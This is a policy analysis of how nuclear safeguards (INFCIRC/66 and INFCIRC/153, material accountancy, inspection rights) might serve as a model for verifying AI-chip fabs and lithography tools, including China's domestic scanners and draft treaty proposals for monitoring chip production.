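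Even a prompt visit would confirm little more than that the tool with the right serial number is in the building that day. Fuel from a safeguarded reactor holds evidence of how the operator has run the reactor. A lithography tool, however, prints whatever pattern the operator loads, so a machine sold for 28-nanometre chips looks much the same after a month of 7-nanometre work. Inspectors would learn more from usage logs and wafer samples, but they would need a right to see them.

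The manufacturer of a chipmaking tool knows more about its condition than an inspector does. ASML's immersion tools need specialised maintenance about every six months, roughly as often as INFCIRC/66 lets inspectors make routine visits to a small reactor. ASML often sends its own engineers to do this work. They can see that the machine is still there, how worn it is and whether someone has modified it. But they come to keep it running, and they work for a company that doesn't want to lose the customer.

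Starting in April 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick privately questioned ASML executives about whether one of the company's EUV machines had reached China. ASML then circulated a document in Washington, which Asia Times described in 2026. In it, the company said that none of the 314 EUV machines in operation or the 26 decommissioned ones was in China, that it automatically detects any loss of connection, and that customers cannot move a machine without its help. US officials said they had information that ASML had exported equipment associated with EUV systems, including some used to transport them, but would not disclose the evidence.

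An inspectorate could try to settle the matter by checking 340 serial numbers. Without an inspectorate, the US government has to weigh a company's records against intelligence that nobody else can examine. ASML's assurance also covers only EUV tools, but Chinese fabs use DUV tools.

The manufacturer is becoming less able to track the machines it has already sold. The House committee cites a Financial Times report from December 2025 that Chinese fabs were upgrading older ASML machines using engineers from other firms and second-hand components. A machine upgraded this way may no longer match the description ASML sold it under.

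The House committee wants the MATCH Act to make servicing any controlled tool in an advanced Chinese fab a violation. This would hurt production, but it would also remove the foreigners who see the tools most often. Negotiators have since softened the text, so that ASML and others would need US permission to service restricted tools instead of being banned from doing so (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which Congress had yet to pass. A licence could require the engineer to report a tool's location and condition, which would make servicing more like inspection, though the reports would go to the US government rather than a neutral agency.

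### Two SMIC buildings and one bridge

Rules that name a particular facility work only if the facility has clear boundaries. Patel and colleagues describe two fabs owned by SMIC, China's largest foundry. One works on advanced logic for AI chips and was on the Entity List. The other officially ran only older processes and was free to import equipment for them. An enclosed bridge connects the fabs, and an automated overhead track in it can carry wafers between them.

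Patel and colleagues argue that, for production purposes, this is a single fab with one continuous cleanroom. A wafer could leave the restricted building, go through an imported machine next door and return for its remaining steps. The machine would never move, so its buyer could truthfully say where it was.

Their evidence that SMIC does this is the layout, which shows an opportunity for diversion but does not prove that diversion happened. They also found similar layouts. Pengjin High-Tech, an unlisted company, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced logic, and an unlisted fab called Pensun is next to SMIC. A supplier could even deliver a tool to a warehouse, and the buyer could later move it into any fab.

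INFCIRC/66 safeguards would have worked better in the case of the bridge, because they follow material into whatever plant handles it. A similar rule for chips would make the wafer an accountable item. If a wafer had passed through an imported tool, inspectors would follow it across the bridge.

That would be a heavy burden in a fab where every wafer goes through hundreds of steps, many of them on imported machines. Patel and colleagues recommend a simpler remedy: treat all fabs in China as interchangeable and assume that nobody can control end use once a tool is in the country. Fedasiuk and Torres similarly propose that US officials presume against any export of advanced lithography tools to China.

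A named list is also slow, and a fab may already have all the tools it needs by the time governments agree that it is advanced. The House committee points to Huali Microelectronics, which Reuters reported was preparing a 7-nanometre line in Shanghai. At the time of the committee's report, Huali's fab was not on the Entity List and US allies had not restricted it.

### China's own lithography tools

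An export triggers all of these rules, so they do not cover a tool that a Chinese company builds and sells to a Chinese fab, just as INFCIRC/66 did not cover a reactor that a state built alone. How much this gap matters depends on what China can build. News reports often conflate three achievements: a prototype that works in a laboratory, a tool that prints saleable chips in a customer's fab, and a factory that produces such tools in quantity.

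Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed China's prototype EUV machine early that year. The team included former ASML engineers, and Huawei was coordinating the wider project. According to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, the team reportedly used parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand. The machine was operational but had made no working chips. Asia Times gives 2028 as the government's target for production and 2030 as the more realistic date.

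Some specialists think even 2030 is too early. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype of an EUV light source, one of the hardest parts of the machine. It produces 15 watts, and the company says 90% of it is Chinese-made (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). The company promises a commercial version in three to five years. The prototype's power is far below what a chip factory needs, and experts doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, said that China had earlier announced a DUV machine, but that he had yet to hear of it in mass production.

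Immersion DUV is further along. In July 2026 a source told Reuters that the state-owned Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology had begun mass production, meaning about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027 (The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, 2026). The source expected the machine to need more testing and said it was far from matching ASML's. Within days, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered the first five machines, which were undergoing trials in fabs.

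These machines are therefore somewhere between a prototype and a working tool. In a note quoted by Reuters, JP Morgan's analysts said the trials still have to establish how many good chips the machines yield, how precisely they align layers, how fast they run and whether they stay reliable over thousands of wafers. For comparison, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that ASML makes about 130 such machines a year.

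In the newest report, from November, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), some of whose staff had joined Aishengna, claimed that more than 90% of the key components in its wafer-printing systems were Chinese and that the equipment was moving into volume production (DIGITIMES, *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing*, 2026). A high share of domestic parts would make the machines harder to stop with export controls, but it does not show how well they print.

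In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected Chinese immersion tools to reach commercial scale in the mid-2030s. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) treated the news about Aishengna the next month as an embarrassment for that forecast. The forecast could still prove right, because five machines on trial are far from commercial scale. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, puts the first viable Chinese machine for 7-nanometre chips later still, by 2038.

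### The replication clause and a reverse-engineered scanner

The tool controls have no equivalent to the replication clause in the 1978 nuclear guidelines. The foreign direct product rule comes closest because it can cover a tool made with US technology, but officials first have to establish that the maker used that technology. Under the replication clause, inspectors don't have to establish a link because one is presumed for at least 20 years.

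Suppose the Netherlands had let ASML sell China an immersion lithography scanner on the same terms, and the scanner had begun operating in 2024. China's government would have had to accept inspection of every scanner "of the same type" that began operating from then until at least 2044. Aishengna's machines use the same physical process as ASML's, so they would have joined the inventory in 2026, even if the company had copied nothing.

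The presumption would be as useful for scanners as it was for reprocessing plants, because copying a tool leaves little proof. Patel and colleagues report that Chinese fabs often install a domestic tool beside its foreign equivalent and run the same experiments on both, so that engineers can use the foreign tool's data to calibrate the domestic one. This doesn't require any transfer of documents, and the supplier would struggle to show afterwards what the recipient had learned.

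The Shenzhen EUV machine would be harder to cover. ASML has never shipped an EUV tool to China, as Stanciuc notes, so no one could have attached the clause to a delivery. The same was true of Pakistan's centrifuges. A clause attached to DUV sales would probably not cover the machine either. EUV tools use a different kind of light and direct it with mirrors instead of lenses, so they would probably count as a different type. The second-hand ASML parts would be covered only if the original supplier had imposed a condition that bound later buyers.

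If China had received even one EUV tool under the replication clause, a different design would not have been enough to exempt its own tools. A group at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics uses a solid-state laser to turn tin into glowing plasma, while ASML uses a carbon dioxide laser. One Chinese commentator quoted by Asia Times says this avoids more than 2,000 ASML patents. The different laser would be a much weaker defence against the replication clause than against patent claims, since both methods make EUV light by firing a laser at tin.

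All this is hypothetical, because a supplier has to impose the clause at the time of sale, and China has already received hundreds of immersion tools without it.

### How much China still needs imports

Those who want tighter controls reply that a few domestic scanners change little while Chinese fabs depend on imported ones. Current figures are consistent with this. Chinese buyers took 70% of ASML's DUV tools in 2024, from which Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that China acquired close to 90 immersion scanners that year. That is more than three times the 25 or so that Aishengna plans to build in 2026 and 2027 combined. They also estimate that China has several hundred DUV machines in total, which could print 1.6 million dies for Huawei's AI chips in 2026.

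China spent $38 billion on equipment and services from the leading foreign toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022 according to CNAS. Part of that was stockpiling, and China's share of ASML's sales fell from about a third in 2025 to roughly 16% in the first half of 2026. But the scanners already delivered will keep working for years, and with regular servicing they may last for 30.

CNAS argues that suppliers can apply pressure most quickly by withholding servicing, and that the fleet would degrade significantly within a year without ASML's maintenance. Reports that Chinese fabs use second-hand parts and independent engineers suggest the decline could be slower. Nobody outside the fabs knows how many machines they can already maintain without ASML.

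China's dependence on foreign suppliers is falling faster for other tools. Chinese firms' share of their home market for chipmaking equipment rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, according to CSIS, and reached 40% for both etching and thin-film deposition tools. CSIS attributes much of this to the export controls themselves, which gave Chinese fabs a reason to buy domestic tools they had previously avoided. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, makes a similar argument against the MATCH Act. CNAS counters that China has pursued self-sufficiency for more than a decade and will continue whatever its suppliers do, so tighter rules can only slow its progress. The controls probably do both, delaying China's most advanced chips while creating customers for the Chinese toolmakers that will one day make the controls irrelevant.

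China's dependence on imported consumables may last the longest. Every exposure needs photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and Chinese suppliers hold less than 1% of the market for the type that immersion scanners use, according to James. A Chinese-built scanner that uses imported resist is like a domestically built reactor that uses imported heavy water. Heavy water suppliers could ask for inspections, and a resist supplier could in principle do the same until Chinese firms learned to make the resist too.

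## Safeguards on all nuclear material in a state

Conditions on the sale of heavy water or photoresist work only while the buyer needs the supplier. Comprehensive safeguards do not depend on a sale, so they also cover nuclear material that a state enriches or produces on its own.

### One inventory, whatever the origin

The model text is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153. In paragraph 1, the state agrees to accept safeguards on "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" on its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. Source material means natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium, and special fissionable material includes plutonium. Paragraph 2 gives the IAEA the "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all this material.

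The only purpose of the safeguards is to verify that the state does not divert its nuclear material to nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices". The quoted phrase rules out India's argument that a peaceful explosion is a peaceful use.

Paragraph 41 requires the agency to keep a single inventory of this material "irrespective of its origin". The state in the earlier example imported a reactor, copied it and made 20 kg of plutonium a year, of which inspectors could account for 10 kg. Under a comprehensive agreement, all 20 kg would be on the inventory. Inspectors could also visit the domestic fuel plant and stay at the reprocessing plant after the last imported fuel had left. The second reactor would come under safeguards because of the uranium inside it, whether the engineers had copied the design or invented it.

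Several complicated rules in INFCIRC/66 therefore became unnecessary. INFCIRC/153 has no 30% rule for mixed reactor fuel and no provision for swapping safeguarded plutonium for unsafeguarded plutonium, because the state should have no unsafeguarded plutonium in peaceful use. It keeps the exemptions for small amounts of material.

The agreement lasts only as long as the state remains in the NPT. While it is in force, the state can have its older item-specific agreements suspended but not cancelled. If the state left the treaty, safeguards on its imported reactor could therefore resume, but its home-built one would no longer be checked.

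### Equipment, mines and submarines

Unlike an INFCIRC/66 inventory, which can list a reactor, an INFCIRC/153 inventory lists only nuclear material. Equipment matters only because of the material it holds or will hold. A workshop that builds centrifuges but never handles uranium is outside the agreement, and so is a store of heavy water. The 1971 text requires the state to describe a new plant "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced" and leaves the exact deadline to a separate document. A state could therefore legally build most of an enrichment plant before telling the IAEA. The IAEA has since moved the deadline forward and, according to its glossary, now expects preliminary design information as soon as a state decides to build.

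Paragraph 33 excludes mining and ore processing. Full safeguards begin when uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment and leaves the plant or process stage that purified it. Before that point, the state reports only imports and exports for nuclear purposes. Uranium concentrate that a state mines and uses at home does not appear in the accounts until it has been purified. If the state also has a secret purification plant, inspectors have no figure for mine output that would show them some uranium is missing.

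Paragraph 14 concerns military uses other than explosives, chiefly submarine propulsion. The NPT does not ban these, so a state may take nuclear material out of safeguards for such a use. It must first tell the IAEA, confirm that it has not promised to use that material only for peaceful purposes, and undertake not to make explosives with it. The state and the IAEA then agree on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material, but the IAEA has no right to approve the military activity or see classified information about it. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

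This rule is weaker than the one in INFCIRC/66, which bars any military purpose. Submarine fuel can be highly enriched, so a state could use the exemption to keep weapons-grade uranium away from inspectors for years. According to the IAEA's 1989 study, no state had yet made such an arrangement. The study also describes a comprehensive agreement with Albania, then outside the NPT, that has no such exemption.

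### From the national accounts to the strategic points

Comprehensive safeguards rely on bookkeeping by the state. Under paragraph 7, each state must run a national system that measures and records its nuclear material, and the IAEA checks that system's findings with its own measurements. States may also run such a system together, as Euratom, the European nuclear authority, does for its members. In 1989 the IAEA treated the ten members without nuclear weapons as a single area and required no advance notice of shipments between them.

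The state sends the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The agency builds its inventory from this report and sends inspectors to check it.

The state also supplies design information for each plant, showing the layout, how material flows through it and how the operator measures the material. If a design is especially sensitive, inspectors can study it on the state's premises instead of taking it to Vienna. They may visit the plant to confirm that it matches the design information.

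The agency uses these designs to divide plants into material balance areas, which are zones where someone can measure everything that enters or leaves and take stock of everything inside when necessary. A small reactor might be one area, while a reprocessing plant might have separate areas for its fuel store, its chemical process and its product store. The state can ask for a special area around a commercially secret process step, so that inspectors can measure what goes in and out without seeing the step.

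The agency then selects strategic points, places that together let inspectors get all the information they need under normal conditions, by measuring material or installing seals and cameras. The state and the agency write these details into "subsidiary arrangements", which they should try to complete within 90 days.

After that, the state reports receipts, shipments and other changes within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur, and sends a full balance within 30 days of each stocktaking. The operator keeps records for at least five years. For a planned export of more than one effective kilogram, the state normally gives at least two weeks' notice before packing begins, so that inspectors can identify and seal the material. Responsibility passes to the receiving state no later than arrival, so one state or the other is responsible for the material throughout the journey.

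Many states have almost no nuclear material to report and can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of these procedures. According to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), the current version suspends fewer of them than the 1971 original and is not open to a state that has or plans a nuclear facility.

### Three kinds of inspection

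| Inspection | Purpose | Where inspectors may go | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | Check the initial report and later changes; check imports and exports | Any place where the initial report or a related inspection indicates nuclear material, until the strategic points are settled; places where shipments are packed or unpacked | One week, or 24 hours for shipments |
| Routine | Compare reports with records, verify the material, investigate discrepancies | Strategic points and records only | 24 hours for plants and sealed stores with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, one week for others; some visits unannounced |
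| Special | Follow up a reported loss, or fill gaps that the state's information leaves | Further places, in agreement with the state | As soon as possible after consultation |

Inspectors have the widest access at the beginning. Once the subsidiary arrangements name the strategic points, inspectors may visit only those points during routine inspections. They have no routine right to enter the building next door to check what is in it.

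The agreement also limits how much inspecting the agency can do. A plant with no more than 5 effective kilograms of material gets at most one routine inspection a year. Each reactor can receive up to 50 inspector-days a year, where an inspector-day is a visit by one inspector of up to eight hours. For a larger plant that processes plutonium, the annual maximum in inspector-days is 30 times the square root of its inventory or annual throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater. A plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year could therefore receive about 2,680 inspector-days. That is enough to keep two inspectors there around the clock all year, with almost 500 inspector-days to spare, so the limit is not the main obstacle at such plants.

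States may also reject individual inspectors, though the Board can consider repeated refusals, and may send officials to accompany those they accept. The agency must request only the minimum information it needs and avoid hampering the plant's operation.

Inspectors' access to centrifuge enrichment plants required much negotiation. A plant licensed to make fuel for power stations could be adjusted to produce weapons-grade uranium, and the clearest evidence would be in the halls where the centrifuges stand. Operators did not want foreign inspectors to see their designs. In the early 1980s the countries with this technology agreed that inspectors could enter the halls four to twelve times a year at plants up to a certain size, at random and within two hours of asking. Two hours would give the operator time to hide design secrets but not to remove the signs of illegal production. As late as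 early 1990, Britain and Japan were only starting to use the instruments developed for these visits, and the Dutch and German operators were still studying them.

Special inspections can overcome these limits. Paragraph 73 lets the IAEA ask for one if it considers the state's information, including its explanations and the results of routine inspections, "not adequate" for the agency to do its job. The inspection can go beyond the strategic points, and the paragraph does not confine it to places the state has declared.

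The agency must first consult the state, however, and needs its agreement to visit additional places. A state that objects can take the matter to the Board and then to a three-member arbitration tribunal. If the Board decides that access is essential and urgent, it can demand access without waiting for the arbitrators. If the state still refuses, the Board can find that the agency is unable to verify that there has been no diversion, and report this to the UN Security Council. The state cannot take that finding to arbitration. The agency's legal power therefore depends on a political body's willingness to use it, and inspectors cannot enter by force if a state refuses a special inspection, as North Korea did in 1993.

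### The material balance and the significant quantity

Inspectors compare the material that should be in an area with the material that is there. The difference is "material unaccounted for", usually shortened to MUF:

**MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock**

The first three terms give the book inventory, the amount that should remain according to the records. The last term is the physical inventory, the amount the operator finds by measuring all the material.

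Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, takes in 8,000 kg and ships out 7,950 kg. It should have 350 kg left. If the operator finds 335 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 15 kg. Someone may have stolen it, it may be stuck to the inside of pipes, or the measurement of the 8,000 kg may have been slightly off. The MUF can also be negative, when the plant appears to have gained plutonium.

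Inspectors need a standard to judge whether 15 kg is a lot. INFCIRC/153 sets the objective of safeguards as the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities", but does not define either term. The agency later set the significant quantity of plutonium at 8 kg. This figure allows for material lost in manufacturing and is not the same as a critical mass, the least that can sustain a chain reaction. Some critics consider that too high, because a skilled designer could build a bomb with less.

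Material that needs more processing before it can be used in a weapon has a higher limit. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, a significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235, three times the figure for highly enriched uranium. For natural uranium, a significant quantity is 10 tonnes.

Timely detection means finding a diversion before the state can turn the material into a weapon. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) lists the IAEA's goals for detecting the loss of one significant quantity: within one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for material still in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched or natural uranium. The IAEA estimates that a well-prepared state could turn pure plutonium oxide into weapon components in one to three weeks, so even detection within a month might be too late.

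These goals date from 1977. The agency accepted them as provisional guidelines rather than requirements, as *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* points out. Missing them therefore does not breach any safeguards agreement.

### Countable items and bulk material

At most power reactors, nuclear material stays inside sealed fuel assemblies with serial numbers, which inspectors can count and then watch with seals and cameras between visits. Measurement error hardly matters for the count, because an assembly is either there or missing. (They still have to calculate how much plutonium has formed inside each assembly, which is less certain.)

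In bulk plants, such as those for conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing, the material is loose, as a powder, liquid or gas. Operators have to weigh, sample and analyse it, and every measurement has an error. Some material ends up as scrap, some goes out with the waste, and some stays in the equipment.

A reprocessing plant switches from counting items to measuring bulk material and back. Spent fuel arrives as assemblies that inspectors can count. The operator then chops them up and dissolves them in nitric acid, and the plutonium moves in liquid through tanks and pipes behind thick radiation shielding. It is hardest to account for at this stage, because nobody can count it and few people can get near it. At the end it usually becomes powder in sealed cans, which inspectors can count again.

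The difference also affects how a state could divert material. At a reactor it would have to replace stolen assemblies with fakes or defeat a camera. At a bulk plant it could take a little at a time and let the loss pass as measurement error, a method the IAEA calls "diversion into MUF". It could also falsify the measurements, which is why inspectors take their own samples.

### Marvin Miller's criticism and the agency's replies

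At the plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement uncertainty of 1% of throughput in the annual balance would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The 15 kg of missing plutonium in the example above would be well within normal measurement error.

The detection threshold is even higher than 80 kg. If the 80 kg is one standard deviation and the errors follow the usual bell curve, an inspector who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm should raise the alarm when the MUF exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kg. To have a 95% chance of exceeding that line, the true loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger:

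**3.29 × 1% × 8,000 kg = 263 kg**

This is almost 33 significant quantities. If the state took 8 kg, one bomb's worth, the chance of an alarm would rise from 5% to about 6%, so the annual balance would be almost useless for detecting the theft.

Marvin Miller, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this argument in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a US campaign group. Lyman recounts that Miller calculated a threshold of 246 kg for the large reprocessing plant Japan was planning at Rokkasho. Miller concluded that the IAEA could not meet its own goals at large plutonium plants, and argued that those goals were a fair test of whether safeguards worked.

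The agency did not dispute the arithmetic. It had already adopted an easier target for such plants, the "accountancy verification goal", which was based on what instruments could detect. A plant could therefore meet its target while inspectors had little chance of noticing the loss of several bombs' worth of plutonium. The target does not appear in the agency's revised criteria of 1991. Lyman notes that some people saw its removal as a move to stricter standards, but suggests that it could also have been a way to hide poor results.

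IAEA officials maintained that inspectors could safeguard large plants effectively because they did not rely on the annual balance alone. Plutonium has to leave by some physical route, so if inspectors have checked the pipework during construction, sealed the stores and put cameras on the exits, anyone diverting it has to evade those measures as well as the accounting. INFCIRC/153 calls accounting the fundamental measure and surveillance an important complement. The officials' argument is a good reply to anyone who takes 263 kg as the amount a state could divert unnoticed. But cameras cannot measure how much plutonium is in a tank, and officials conceded that they could never entirely rule out a hidden pipe in a large reprocessing plant, which has many pipes and more than a thousand openings in its shielding.

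Better measurements would also help. Some specialists in Miller's time thought an uncertainty of 0.2–0.4% was realistic. At 0.3%, the threshold for the 8,000 kg plant falls to 79 kg, which is much lower but still about ten significant quantities. Lyman found that in 2001 the IAEA's expected uncertainty for reprocessing plants was still 1%.

The most promising reply was to calculate the balance more often, a method called near-real-time accountancy. In one week the plant handles about 154 kg, and 3.29 times 1% of that is only 5 kg. Miller accepted that weekly balances could reveal a sudden loss of 8 kg. However, a full stocktaking takes about a week, so the operator would have to estimate the plutonium in the tanks while the plant was running. A large plant might hold 600 kg in process, and a 1% error on that stock is 6 kg. Slow theft would also remain hard to detect, since a state could take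 8 kg in a year by removing about 150 grams a week.

Lyman lists what happened at real plants over the following fifteen years:

- At a Japanese fuel fabrication plant in Tokai, the MUF had reached about 69 kg of plutonium by 1994. The operator said it was stuck in the equipment. The instrument for measuring it there was accurate only to about 15%, so inspectors could not rule out that 8 kg was missing. The operator eventually spent $100 million on cleaning out and replacing equipment, and in 1996 reported that the figure was below 10 kg.
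- At the Tokai reprocessing plant, Japan admitted in 2003 to a cumulative difference of 206 kg between the plutonium that should have arrived in spent fuel and the amount measured. It later attributed all but 59 kg to waste and radioactive decay.
- At the Thorp plant in Britain, a pipe leaked about 190 kg of plutonium in solution into the building. The leak went unnoticed for eight months, although the operator had described its near-real-time accounting as fully operational.

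Nobody has shown that any of this plutonium was diverted, and the Thorp leak was an accident. The plant's safeguards staff were the first to notice it, after several safety instruments had failed. But a loss of more than 20 significant quantities went undetected for eight months when nobody was trying to hide it, so one month is not a realistic goal for detecting a concealed loss of 8 kg.

Rokkasho was undergoing start-up tests when Lyman wrote, and he considers it the best available test of modern methods. Its designers credited the success of their approach to full cooperation between the IAEA, the state and the operator. Inspectors could not expect such cooperation from a state that was making a bomb. Lyman found no report claiming that the agency could meet its detection goals there.

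### Did the agreement cover only declared material?

The text of INFCIRC/153 does not limit comprehensive safeguards to the material that states declare. Paragraph 2 obliges the agency to ensure safeguards on all material in peaceful activities, and does not contain the word "declared". Paragraph 19 lets the Board act when the agency cannot verify material "required to be safeguarded", which includes material that a state has failed to report. Paragraph 73 allows special inspections at additional places. Even so, people often say that comprehensive safeguards before 1991 covered only declared material. Americans who had recently worked as IAEA inspectors said so in public after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981.

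The US government commissioned a history of the negotiations to establish what the drafters had intended. Researchers finished it in 1984, but the government kept it classified until 1996. In a 1989 study, the IAEA described the coverage of safeguards broadly, as "all peaceful nuclear activities" in a state with such an agreement.

Routine practice was much narrower, and other parts of the same text encouraged this. Inspectors checked the state's accounts at strategic points the state had agreed to. Under paragraph 30, their technical conclusion was a figure for material unaccounted for (MUF) in each material balance area, and an undeclared plant has no such area. The agency had little independent information to justify a special inspection elsewhere. Its 1989 study listed Iraq's facilities using information supplied to the agency, and did not mention the secret weapons programme that inspectors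 uncovered two years later.

Contrary to the common reading, comprehensive safeguards agreements covered undeclared as well as declared nuclear material, although in practice inspectors largely checked only what states had declared. When the IAEA set out to strengthen safeguards in 1993, it separated the proposals it could carry out under existing agreements from those that needed new authority from states. It put some measures for checking that states' declarations were complete in the first group, which would have made no sense if the agreements had covered only declared material.

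A gap between the IAEA's duty and its practice remains in states that have a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol. Hiroshima for Peace reported 45 such states in its 2023 edition. The IAEA is obliged to ensure safeguards on all their nuclear material, but it concluded only that the declared material had remained in peaceful use.

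## What a comprehensive declaration of tools and fabs would cover

INFCIRC/153 put all of a state's peaceful nuclear material on one list, whatever its origin. A chip agreement could do the same for the tools and fabs that make AI chips, including the lithography tools that China now builds for itself. No treaty contains such a clause. The wording below is an illustration, adapted from the basic undertaking in the IAEA text:

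> The State accepts verification of all advanced lithography tools and all advanced fabs in its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere, whoever made, owns or operates them. The only purpose of this verification is to confirm that every AI chip they produce enters an international register. An advanced lithography tool is one that can print, or was designed to print, circuits of the 28-nanometre generation or finer in a single exposure. An advanced fab is any site that holds such a tool or is being built to hold one.

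The declaration would cover tools regardless of who made them, so it would list a scanner from Shanghai Aishengna as well as one from ASML. Inspectors would not need a replication clause, or evidence that Chinese engineers had copied a Dutch design, to cover the Chinese scanner.

The 28-nanometre threshold comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that uses it to define advanced chips. The immersion scanners that Chinese fabs use for AI chips today reach 7 nanometres only by multi-patterning. A definition that covered only tools able to print 7-nanometre circuits in one exposure would miss these scanners, so the 28-nanometre threshold may not be too cautious, even though AI chips are several generations newer.

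Unlike INFCIRC/153, the chip version has to start with the equipment, because a fab's raw material is ordinary silicon.

### Four fabs that test the wording

The draft covers a fab that makes 5-nanometre phone processors even if it has never made an AI chip, because the definition depends on what the tools can do. Scher and colleagues note that most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which also makes phone chips. Such a fab could switch products by loading a different set of patterns, so a declaration limited to fabs that currently make AI chips could be out of date within months. The drawback of the wider definition is that most of the production it covers has nothing to do with AI.

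A research line is a harder case. Nuclear safeguards exempt small quantities, but a similar exemption for small fabs would have to be tiny. Suppose a laboratory has one EUV tool and processes 500 wafers a month. If each wafer holds 60 large dies and half of them work, the line makes 15,000 good dies a month, or 30 per wafer. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. The H100, a widely used AI chip, has one logic die, so chips from a single wafer could exceed that threshold.

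Research lines are also a reason for the definition to cover what a tool was designed to print, as well as what it can print. The EUV prototype in Shenzhen had made no working chips when Reuters reported on it, so China could truthfully say that the machine could not yet print them. The design criterion would still cover it. The capability criterion covers older scanners that engineers have upgraded beyond their original design.

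INFCIRC/153 covers only "peaceful" activities. The draft omits that word because a state could otherwise take its AI chip production off the list by moving it to a defence ministry site. The draft therefore covers military fabs with advanced tools, but not, for example, one that makes radar chips on 90-nanometre equipment. Governments would resist including military fabs. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that future treaties may have to cover even very sensitive military uses of AI, and looks for methods that protect secrets. For sensitive data centres, Scher and colleagues suggest more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors, which could also suit a military fab.

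The fourth case is a foreign-owned fab, such as TSMC's in Arizona. It is in US territory but controlled by a Taiwanese company, so under the draft the US and Taiwanese governments would both declare it. Inspectors could then compare the two declarations, provided the agreement makes one government responsible for the fab's accounts. The phrase "control anywhere" also covers a fab that a member state's company builds in a country outside the agreement.

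Taiwan is a bigger problem for the drafters because China claims the island. A clause about each state's "territory" would raise the question of who declares TSMC's main fabs, and negotiators would probably need a separate arrangement for them.

### What published proposals would monitor

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Under their draft treaty, an international technical body would monitor every plant that makes or might make AI chips. It would follow the logic dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from fabrication through testing and packaging until the finished chips were in a declared data centre. A plant would have to stop making AI chips whenever the body could not track its output. The United States and China, the first two members of the treaty's executive council,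 could also cap annual production so that no state could build up a surplus and then leave the treaty.

The draft is stricter about chipmaking tools than about chips. It presumes approval for sales of AI chips between members, but selling a tool requires consent from both the United States and China, even within one country. Scher and colleagues argue that an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a state that joined, built up a chip industry and then withdrew could keep making chips for many years.

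Aishengna would therefore need American consent to sell a scanner to SMIC, which is a much larger concession than listing the scanner. Yet the draft's article on chip production does not require a list of tools that fabs already have, although the article on chips requires a list of existing clusters within 120 days. The article on chip production also regulates sales and transfers, so it might not cover a scanner that a company built for its own use. A comprehensive declaration would cover both existing tools and scanners built in-house, without giving the United States a veto over business inside China.

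An earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), proposes that key plants register with a central verifier. Inspectors would use visits, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits to check that each fab has the capacity it claims and makes nothing unauthorised. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set this up in less than a year, and could track components and tools such as EUV machines in one to three years. The researchers have low confidence in most of these estimates, which assume political will on the scale of the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They count fewer than 20 facilities that make the most advanced AI chips, but a 28-nanometre threshold would include many more.

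*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that inspectors could limit a working fab to a maximum number of chips or to a list of authorised designs. It also suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a fab has shut down. A shutdown would be the easiest of the three to verify, since inspectors would only have to establish that nothing was running. They would have to count the fab's output to enforce a maximum, and know which designs it was printing to enforce a list.

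*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), another Oxford paper, instead examines whether someone has tampered with a chip during design or manufacture. It finds that no single technique gives enough protection and recommends several layers of checks, carried out by neutral third parties and strictest for the most critical chips. An agreement would need such checks if it relied on monitoring devices built into the chips. These checks would not show how many chips a fab had made, since 10,000 undeclared chips could all match the approved design.

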